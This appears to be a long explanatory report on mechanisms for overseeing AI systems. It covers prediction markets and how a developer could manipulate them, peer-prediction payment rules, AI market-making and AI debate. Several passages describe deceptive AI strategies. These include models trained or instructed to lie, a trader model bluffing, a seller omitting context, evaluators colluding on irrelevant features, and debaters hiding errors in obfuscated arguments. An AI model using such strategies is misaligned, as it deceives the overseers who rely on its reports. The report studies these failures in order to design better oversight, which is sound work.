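*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studied people who have to act on market prices. Eight traders had enough information between them to identify which of three possible states was true, but none could identify it alone. Four managers watched the prices and then voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost each manager 400, and keeping the status quo earned each 100. In some rounds, two of the traders would gain 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

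Without manipulators, the contract on the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 75% when everyone knew they were there, and to 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators being present. At 68% accuracy, following the price still earned an average of 0.68 × 400 − 0.32 × 400 = 144 points, against 100 for changing nothing. But managers often ignored the prices or voted against them, and earned less than they would have without looking at the market. Even in rounds with no manipulators, managers who thought there might be some gave up 37% of the possible gain. A developer might therefore be able to discredit an alarming price just by starting a rumour that someone had rigged it.

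Laboratory markets last minutes, so they can't show how long a price distortion persists. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) experimented on 817 live markets at Manifold, a site whose users traded a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. The researchers randomly raised the price in each market by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and was about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

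Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders treat the price itself as evidence, so a random push to the price changes what they believe. Markets with more traders recovered faster, losing 33% of the distortion in a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer traders. Recovery also seemed faster when the forecasting site Metaculus had an estimate for the same question, though that difference might be due to chance.

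They repeated the experiment with smaller pushes in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. The distortion appeared to fade more quickly but did not disappear within the six days for which they had complete data. The average push cost only $15.72. These markets were small, and a contract on a famous company's next model would attract more people looking for mistakes. But a more expensive push might last longer, because correcting it takes more money and other traders may assume that anyone spending so much knows something.

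Hanson's formula shows how much it would cost the developer to distort the price. Suppose the chance of harm is 70%, and the developer pushes the price from 0.70 down to 0.50. With b = 100, it expects to lose $8.20, the same amount that the researcher expected to gain by moving the price the other way. If the sponsor sets b at a million, the developer's expected loss is about $82,000, and the sponsor risks $693,000. A company with a major release at stake could easily afford $82,000. It might have to pay repeatedly if other traders kept correcting the price, but they would need both money and evidence to do so.

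### Insiders and thin markets

The people with the best evidence about an event are often not supposed to bet on it. In January 2026, someone with a new account on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange, bet about $32,000 on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces seized him hours later, and the bettor made more than $400,000. The following month, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

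If accuracy were the only concern, a sponsor would welcome trades by insiders, since it is paying for private knowledge. But people who trade against insiders lose money, and those who expect to meet insiders stop trading. An engineer who has bet that a launch will be late also has a reason to delay it. And if METR's staff could trade on what they read at Anthropic, their bets would leak evidence that Anthropic had redacted. A company will probably forbid its employees and outside evaluators from trading on public markets, which leaves those markets to people who know less.

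A private market inside the company avoids the leak, and Google and Microsoft have tried one. Employees would need to be sure their managers couldn't see who had bet against a launch. The company would also choose the questions and decide whether outsiders saw the prices.

Public markets on useful questions are often thin, meaning few people trade in them. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis by the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, an American exchange, was on sport. The analysis identified 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Their accuracy had not improved since early 2025. Heavier trading was associated with better forecasts only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample.

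A few dozen markets on AI had attracted $25 million, but the analysis judged them too poor to guide anyone's decisions. Many were about which company's model would rank best that week in a public vote. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19, which averaged $8,000 each, show how a thin market can fail when it matters. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level in the last days of 2021, but a week later the Omicron variant had pushed cases past it.

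A sponsor can use Hanson's program to fix the shortage of trading partners, but the subsidy doesn't create evidence. If only the developer can run the tests relevant to a question, outsiders will be guessing whatever value of b the sponsor chooses.

### Who decides what happened

Settlement is the official decision on how a question turned out. At this stage, traders' distrust of each other becomes distrust of whoever makes that decision. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit. If the answer remains in dispute, holders of a separate cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and those who hold more get more votes.

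In March 2025 these voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not yet done so. One holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the answer went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds. That summer the voters decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, although many news organisations had described his outfit at a NATO summit as one. That market had more than $200 million in trades. Polymarket also refused to count the raid on Venezuela as an invasion, and people who had bet on an invasion objected.

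Anyone could watch these events on television, but it is far harder to establish whether an AI model "contributed substantially" to a cyberattack, and the developer may hold the only records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a more serious everyday problem than outright intimidation is that traders look for contracts whose official wording differs from what everyone takes the question to mean, and profit from the difference.

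The people who gather evidence for settling a market also need sensible incentives. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated markets on whether datasets would appear by a certain date, with a monitor who supplied news about them. When the sponsor paid the monitor for each report rather than for new evidence, the monitor filed the same news repeatedly, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. The companies and traders were invented, so the figures mean little, but anyone who pays evaluators by the number of faults they report could face the same problem.

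Chen and colleagues want the people who settle a contract to have no part in trading it. They would also specify the acceptable sources in advance and allow time for objections before an answer becomes final. They argue that exchanges should refuse contracts that reward someone for causing the event. A bet that a model will help with a crime is one example.

*An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* proposes betting on the result of a specific experiment, judged by a method everyone accepts beforehand. The test that the statistician and the tester agreed on would be suitable, and a market could open on whether the model will pass it. The price would forecast the test result, but the panel would still have to decide how much they can infer from it about real use. Other schemes score each report against other people's reports instead of settling bets on an outcome, which has its own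 risks.

### When the price decides the release

A panel would most like to know how much harm a model will do if they release it. The natural contract pays $1 if the model causes serious harm after release, and refunds everyone if the panel does not release it. Markets of this kind are called decision markets, and Hanson has proposed using them to govern countries.

The price of such a contract can mislead even when every trader is honest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model is unsafe and would cause harm, and the red team catches an unsafe model 80% of the time. Traders expect the panel to release the model only if the red team finds nothing. The chance of a release is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76%, and the chance of a harmful release is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. The contract should trade at 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 cents. That price is correct for models that get released, because the red team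 has screened out most of the unsafe ones. If the panel took it as the risk of releasing the model today and cancelled the red team's work to save time, the risk would be 30%.

Using the price to decide whether to release the model creates a second problem. Suppose the panel will release the model if the price is below 10 cents, and the price is now 5 cents. A trader has strong private evidence that the chance of harm is 40%. If she buys until the price reaches 40 cents, the panel blocks the release, everyone gets a refund, and she earns nothing for her warning. If she stops at 9.9 cents, the panel releases the model and, with b = 100, she can expect to gain about $24. She therefore makes more money by hiding most of what she knows and letting a dangerous model through.

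Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues worked out a remedy in 2011. The panel must sometimes decide at random, so that every option has some chance whatever the price, and must scale up the payments when it takes an unlikely option. Suppose it releases the model with probability 95% when the price is below 10 cents and 5% when it is above, and divides all gains and losses by the probability of the option it took. The trader can now expect to gain about $56 by pushing the price to 40 cents, and still only $24 by holding back. The refund no longer wipes out her reward, because the panel still releases the model 5% of the time, and her gains and losses are then multiplied by 20.

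Random release also removes the first problem, since models released by lottery are a fair sample. A lottery that actually overrides the price gives traders a causal effect to forecast, although Astral Codex Ten seems right that wording alone cannot make a conditional market express a causal claim.

The lottery would give the panel a one-in-twenty chance of releasing a model that the best-informed trader considered 40% likely to cause serious harm. The trader would also have to put about $920 at risk instead of $46, and if the market opened at 5 cents, the sponsor's largest possible loss would rise from about $300 to $6,000. Reducing the chance of a random release would raise both amounts further. No responsible panel could use such a lottery when the possible harm is catastrophic.

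Random choice is more acceptable when the decision is harmless. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments*, a market priced 41 studies, and other researchers repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the rest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. An oversight body could use a similar method to choose models for expensive audits. It could open a market on what a full audit of each model would find, then audit the models with the most worrying prices and a few others chosen at random. Traders would learn the audit results for some unsuspected models, and no model would be released by chance. But the prices would only forecast what audits find, and an audit can miss the same faults every time.

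### AI systems as forecasters

AI traders could partly solve the problem of thin markets, because they can study thousands of questions that no person would bother with. Whether that helps depends on how good their forecasts are, and the evidence on this changed quickly during 2025 and 2026.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best entries in a contest for AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points behind on Metaculus' relative accuracy score (95% confidence interval about 11 to 29). In spring 2026, 173 bots entered and the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions. The professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that they had won every comparison so far, but the gap had almost closed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions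 from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by only 0.26 points per question.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. No AI system had won the cup until September, when AI systems took the first two places, as AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

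The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a separate comparison, points the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly, had predicted that AI would not forecast world events meaningfully better than trained people. Parity is consistent with that prediction, but another year of progress at the recent rate would contradict it.

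*The copier line* questions what these scores measure. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price in a prediction market. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore score well by copying the market price, but it would then add no information as a trader in a market.

Skill at forecasting the news may also not extend to judging research. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues tested several automated methods, including artificial markets, in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026), and none could distinguish findings that replicate from findings that don't. Those methods were specialised tools, so their failure is weak evidence about the best general models of late 2026.

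Low cost is the clearest advantage. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. It put the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040 at 7%, and a rival company's system put it at 8.8%. Both systems may depend on similar models and the same websites, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Chen and colleagues recommend counting copies of one AI agent as a single source. A market full of such copies could look busy and liquid while reflecting little more than one opinion. If they all ran on the developer's own model, that opinion might also be the one under investigation.

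### Markets as a way to train and question AI

*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes using a market to oversee AI. One model, the market maker, predicts the probability that a human judge will assign to an answer at the end of the process. A second model, the trader, earns a reward for the argument that moves this prediction furthest. The judge sees the arguments as they accumulate, and the exchange continues until the trader can't shift the prediction any further. The developer then trains the market maker to match the judge's final view.

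A misleading argument should not survive, because the trader earns a reward for exposing it at the next step. But this requires each model to optimize only for its reward at the current step. A trader that looked ahead could make a false argument to collect a second reward for refuting it, which is the bluff that Chen and Pennock describe. The process converges on what the judge believes after hearing every argument, so the market maker will learn to reproduce any of the judge's mistakes that no argument can correct.

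*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version without a human judge or any training. A model answered a question and gave a probability, then a second copy of the model argued for the largest possible change. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first answer and the last.

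| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The gains were uneven, and some strong models did not improve with the procedure. GPT-OSS-120B became less accurate on four of the five tests. Since the comparison was with a model's first attempt, part of the improvement may come from letting it try again. More importantly for oversight, the same model played both trader and market maker, every question had a known answer, and Gho and colleagues did not test a trader that was trying to deceive. When the supervised system is more capable, the trader knows more than the market maker and may have its own aims.

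Some dishonest strategies don't require any false statements. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) considers an AI system that sells facts to a less informed buyer. The buyer starts with a 10% probability for some event. One fact raises it to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems once she has read it, the seller earns more by leaving out the second fact. With logarithmic scoring, the first fact alone appears to be worth 0.31 and the two together only 0.04.

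Their solution lets other sellers offer information about the information, so someone can earn money by supplying the missing context. The buyer also has to remember what she learns while deciding what to buy. In their example, she learns that a bean is poisonous and then, while deciding whether to buy that warning, learns that boiling removes the poison. If she forgets the second fact before choosing her dinner, she will avoid the bean needlessly.

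Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the same idea to extend Hubinger's proposal beyond yes-or-no questions. They reward an AI system for how much its information improves the judge's decision after others have had a chance to add to that information. They have built a working server for the market in information. They call the oversight version imperfect because they do not yet have a tight enough guarantee of how close it comes to the best result when the AI systems follow their own interests.

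## Paying evaluators when the true answer never arrives

Traders in a prediction market get paid once someone settles the question, but many questions about AI systems never get settled. We may never learn whether a model had a hidden aim, or whether a company's safety argument was sound when the company made it. For such questions, peer prediction offers a family of payment rules that pay each evaluator according to how her report relates to the other evaluators' reports.

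### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule is to pay two evaluators whenever they agree. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw, and that each evaluator reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the other. When an evaluator finds signs of a flaw, there is still about a 62% chance that her colleague will say "safe", because flaws are rare and her own evidence may be misleading. To maximize her chance of being paid, she will therefore say "safe" too.

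*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a way round this. The evaluator reports only her own finding. The system uses it to forecast her colleague's report, then scores the forecast against what the colleague does report. In the example, the forecast chance that the colleague will say "unsafe" is 38% if the evaluator reports "unsafe" and 22% if she reports "safe". With logarithmic scoring, an evaluator who has found signs of a flaw expects a score of −0.67 if she admits it and −0.74 if she hides it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own behaviour while the others stay honest. The sponsor can add a fixed sum to keep payments positive.

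Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both evaluators say "safe" every time without looking at anything, each scores −0.24, while honest work earns an average of −0.56. Such uninformative equilibria exist because scores depend only on the reports. If nobody else's report depends on the evidence, an evaluator has no reason to base hers on it either. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof for the simplest case, with two evaluators, one item and two possible verdicts. In that case, any such scoring rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays better.

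The original method also requires the sponsor to know how common flaws are and how accurate the evaluators are, which is difficult with a new kind of AI system.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed that requirement by asking each person for her own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of evaluators say "unsafe" when the group predicted 20%, that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "safe" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

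This works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the model is unsafe will give a higher estimate of how many people share that view than someone who disagrees with her. She therefore expects to score best by reporting her view honestly, even if she knows she is in a minority. Honest reporting by everyone is also the equilibrium that pays evaluators the most. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists medical diagnoses, chess and political forecasts among the method's applications.

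The guarantee depends on a very large number of respondents who started from the same beliefs, so it does little for a panel of five. Researchers have adapted the method to small groups, but in one well-known adaptation everyone can earn the maximum by giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues also doubt that people will make the predictions well, since most of us are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

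The panel could at least use Prelec's method on questions of value, which have no correct answer to bet on. The method might get the biologist and the alignment researcher to say sincerely how bad they think a false rejection would be, but the panel would still need another way to decide whose view should prevail.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) deals with lazy agreement by having each evaluator judge several items. Two evaluators earn a point for agreeing about the same item. The rule then subtracts any agreement between one evaluator's verdict on one item and the other's verdict on a different item. Agreement between verdicts on unrelated items can't come from examining them, so it measures how often the two would agree anyway.

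Now suppose that half the models are unsafe and each evaluator is still right 80% of the time. Two honest evaluators of the same model agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they evaluate different models, their reports match half the time.

| What the two evaluators do | Agreement on the same model | Agreement on different models | Expected score |
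|---|---|---|---|
| Both examine the models and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One is honest and the other tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they find | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both answer by an irrelevant feature that half the models have | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. If everyone reversed their answers, they would be paid the same, but that would be an odd strategy to settle on. The proof assumes that each evaluator is right more than half the time, that their mistakes are independent, that the items look alike before anyone examines them, and that evaluators don't know whose reports will be compared with theirs. Answering by coin toss stops being an equilibrium if there is any chance of comparison with a trusted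 evaluator.

Their rule handles only two verdicts. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to any number of verdicts, such as ratings on a five-point danger scale, where a 4 from one evaluator supports a 5 from another. The sponsor must know which pairs of verdicts tend to occur together, or estimate this from many reports. The guarantee is slightly weaker. No strategy pays more than honest reporting, and ignoring the evidence always pays less, but some ways of distorting the evidence may pay the same.

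The incentive to work honestly is much weaker when flaws are rare. If a share h of models is unsafe and evaluators are right with probability p, the expected score for honest work is 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h). With p = 0.8, this is 0.18 when half of the models are unsafe, but about 0.007 when one in a hundred is. The sponsor would have to pay roughly 25 times as much per point to give evaluators the same reason to look carefully. Most of the payment would then depend on luck.

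### Colluding on something irrelevant

The last row of the table shows the serious problem. Two evaluators who secretly agree to say "unsafe" whenever a model's documentation has an even number of pages would earn almost three times as much as honest ones, without evaluating the model.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers payment rules that use only the evaluators' reports, with no advance knowledge of what honest reports look like statistically. It shows that for every such rule, there are situations in which all the evaluators do better by reporting an irrelevant feature. In its main example, students grade each other's essays, and anyone can see an essay's length or count its spelling mistakes without following the argument. The payment rule cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about spelling.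 By 2016, participants had been truthful in several experiments, but in one they had settled on uninformative answers.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks, in which a trusted evaluator examines some of the items. They also conclude that a sponsor who can make spot checks may be better off dropping peer prediction altogether. Suppose that examining a model properly takes effort worth 0.02 points to an evaluator, and that the trusted evaluator is also right 80% of the time. If the sponsor pays a flat fee for unchecked items and uses the scoring rule only to compare reports on checked items with the trusted evaluator's, honest work is worth the effort once the chance of a check exceeds 0.02/0.18, or about 11%. If the sponsor instead uses peer prediction for unchecked items, the page-counters still earn more than honest evaluators until the sponsor checks (0.50 − 0.18 + 0.02)/0.50, or 68%,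 of the items.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues disagree partly because they assume that rewards cost the sponsor nothing, as with grades or points, so the sponsor can make rewards depend heavily on each check. A sponsor that pays in cash would need either large payments or frequent checks. Someone must also be able to do the checking, which is feasible for faults in computer code but much less so for a model's hidden aims.

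All these guarantees also assume that evaluators care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants it to get more customers. Similarly, if a favourable verdict helps the consultant on the panel keep a £50,000 contract, a few hundred pounds for honesty is unlikely to change her vote.

### A market that settles itself

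Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer prediction with Hanson's market rule. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and each give a probability. After every forecast the market closes with a small probability α. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. The final k participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

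r ln(q_t / q_(t−1)) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q_t) / (1 − q_(t−1))),

where q_t is her forecast, q_(t−1) is the one before it and r is the last. If the researcher raises the forecast from 0.30 to 0.50 and the market closes at 0.60, he earns 0.6 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.17. If everyone simply repeats the number they found, they all earn nothing.

The last forecaster's prediction is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecast and so knows the most. But those forecasts include the researcher's, so he might exaggerate his to influence her. The rule therefore leaves a gap of k people between them. Each brings new evidence, and together they dilute his influence until exaggerating no longer earns him more. A sponsor who wants about 20 scored forecasts and a gap of 10 would set α at 1/30, and each participant would then have about a 29% chance of receiving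 the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if participants are rational, share the same starting beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence that are independent once the truth is fixed. Each participant may take part only once. The concerned and sceptical camps in the AI-risk project did not share starting beliefs. Evidence about an unreleased model also tends to come only from its developer, and if that source is misleading, the last forecaster will be wrong along with everyone else. A developer who could enter under several names might supply the forecast that settles the market.

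The 2023 paper left experiments to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, is more skeptical of ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, because nothing outside such a market anchors the price. The review describes one replication market that researchers settled this way after the replications took too long. The prices were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected a normal settlement, so the result is little evidence of how they would trade if they did not expect one.

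### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI systems that are much more capable than whatever is checking them. Several models answer the same question in free text, including their reasoning. A small scoring model then estimates the probability of one model's answer, A_t, with and without having read another model's answer, A_s. The model that wrote A_s receives

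log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

which is high if its answer made the other one easier to predict. The procedure repeats this for every pair. The scoring model doesn't have to know the right answer, only to notice when one text helps it anticipate another.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer, in each of 120,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even when that grader had 7 billion parameters.

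A separate test checked whether scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap between the grader and the models grew. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader, while peer prediction still worked at differences of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scoring model to a juror. A weak juror depends on witnesses more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror a great deal and false testimony does obvious damage.

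That would be very useful for scalable oversight, but some of the detailed results are less encouraging. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a scoring model of 0.5 billion parameters, 44% with one of 3 billion and 74% with one of 7 billion. In another test, scores from the 0.5-billion model correlated weakly with correctness (0.19), and scores from a 7-billion model correlated negatively (−0.16). Direct grading by a 7-billion model correlated better than either (0.24), so a sponsor with a competent grader should probably use it instead.

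The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. Across topics within a subject, it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judgements about whether a model is safe to release may well resemble the humanities more than mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of liars among four models. With a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, deception scored higher than honesty when at least half of the four lied. A much smaller scoring model was more reliable, though its results were mixed when three of the four lied. Most of the deceptive models lied because they were instructed to, but the main pattern also held for one that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. These experiments did not test a model that understands the scoring rule and looks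 for a way to coordinate with others.

One version of the theory covers models that start from different beliefs, but it requires a large and varied pool. The formula requires about 630 answering models and as many scoring models if the two measures of variation in the theorem add up to 1, there are two possible answers, and the sponsor accepts a gain from lying of up to 0.1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Fewer models might be enough in practice, but using only five would be hard to justify.

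Related work also finds that comparison methods can be harder to fool than AI graders. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) measured how often methods ranked pairs of faithful answers above pairs that included a problematic one. Guessing would score 0.5. After deliberate attempts to disguise the answers, the best comparison method stayed above 0.70, while AI graders fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has AI evaluators score one another and proves that honest reporting is each one's best strategy, but it covers only factual questions.

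### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

Nearly all of these results depend on evaluators making independent mistakes, but AI evaluators often learn from much the same data. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the predictions of models trained on overlapping information.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would reward AI evaluators for making the same mistakes. Suppose two evaluators are each right 80% of the time, but what they both learned makes them always reach the same verdict, right or wrong, on a share c of the items. Their expected score is then 0.18 + 0.32c. At c = 0.5 they earn 0.34, and two identical copies (c = 1) earn 0.50, the same as the page-counters. Two copies that were right only 60% of the time would also earn 0.50. Subtracting the agreement on different items doesn't help, because the shared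 mistakes are tied to particular items. Since the copies reason alike, they could also base their verdicts on the same irrelevant feature without communicating.

A person working alongside the copies would be at a disadvantage. When compared with one of them, she earns 0.18 if she judges honestly and independently, but up to 0.50 if she learns to guess what the copies will say. She would lose money by reporting a flaw she knows they overlook, although that is the most valuable report she could make.

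A self-settling market has a similar weakness. Ten copies of one model between the researcher and the final forecast add little new evidence and barely reduce his influence. Using models from different developers should help somewhat, and Qiu and colleagues found the same general pattern when they mixed three model families.

The sponsor could also plant flaws in some models, as in an auditing game, and pay evaluators for their verdicts on those models. But this would expose only shared mistakes about the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.

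## AI systems that argue before a judge

Payment rules that compare evaluators' reports fail when evaluators share a mistake, because nobody gains by pointing it out. Debate rewards one AI system for exposing another's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge only has to recognise which side has the better case, not solve the problem.

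### How a debate works

Suppose the question is whether a program contains a security hole. One system answers yes and the other no. The two are often copies of the same model. They take turns making short statements, and each can read the other's. After a fixed number of turns, the judge picks a winner, and the winner gains a reward that the loser loses. The developer trains the systems on these rewards over many debates. Neither system gains by going easy on the other, as with Dewatripont and Tirole's paid advocates.

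The proposal to have AI systems argue before a judge depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, a system that falsely calls a program safe has to defend every line, while its opponent needs to find only one input that breaks the program.

Debate lets a judge assess arguments far too large to read. For example, a claim might follow from ten smaller claims, each of which follows from ten more, and so on for six levels, ending in a million claims simple enough for the judge to check. The opponent disputes one of the first ten, then one of the ten beneath it, and after six choices the judge checks a single claim. If the original claim is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must also be false, and a capable opponent can follow the false claims down to one the judge can check. If the original claim is true and the argument for it is sound, every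 path ends at a true claim.

Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. A judge who can do only a modest amount of work can use evidence from a single adviser to check answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins certain board games, for which there may be no short proof. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, even when the task is complex.

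These results assume that both systems play perfectly, that the judge makes no mistake about the simple claim at the end, and that the question has a correct answer, so no version of debate can settle a disagreement about values. Perfect play could require an impossible amount of computing, but in 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed versions in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against an opponent with far more.

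### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can also hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose it supports a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and finding that step would take more computing power than either system has. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a correct one and losing. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

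Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with a new procedure in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks the claim into steps as before. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each step is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that step.

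In the example, the estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Neither system can distinguish the false step from the others, so the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. But together the estimates imply that about one of the 100 steps is false, which is enough to reject the argument.

This protection also makes it harder for an honest prover to defend a true claim. If the claim depends on 100 steps and the estimator gives each a 99% probability, the argument looks as doubtful as the dishonest one. The prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong, and some true claims may not have one. The guarantee also holds only if both systems play close to their best strategies, which ordinary training may not achieve.

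### The first comparisons

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it considers correct, which is closer to how people use AI.

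Results from 2024 depended heavily on what the judge could see. Akbir Khan and colleagues hid a story from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. Debate worked well, with human judges answering up to 88% of the questions correctly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters and found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used hidden stories and found that training debaters against copies of themselves helped the judge. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, was sometimes too easy to beat. In one earlier experiment, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

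These experiments suggest that debate is good at giving a judge evidence she lacks. Evaluators who distrust each other also need to know whether debate can change the mind of a judge who already has an opinion.

### Judges who have already taken sides

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream scientific beliefs about the disease and half had sceptical ones. For each claim, a judge gave a first answer, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant. The table shows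 the share of correct answers before and after the questioning.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

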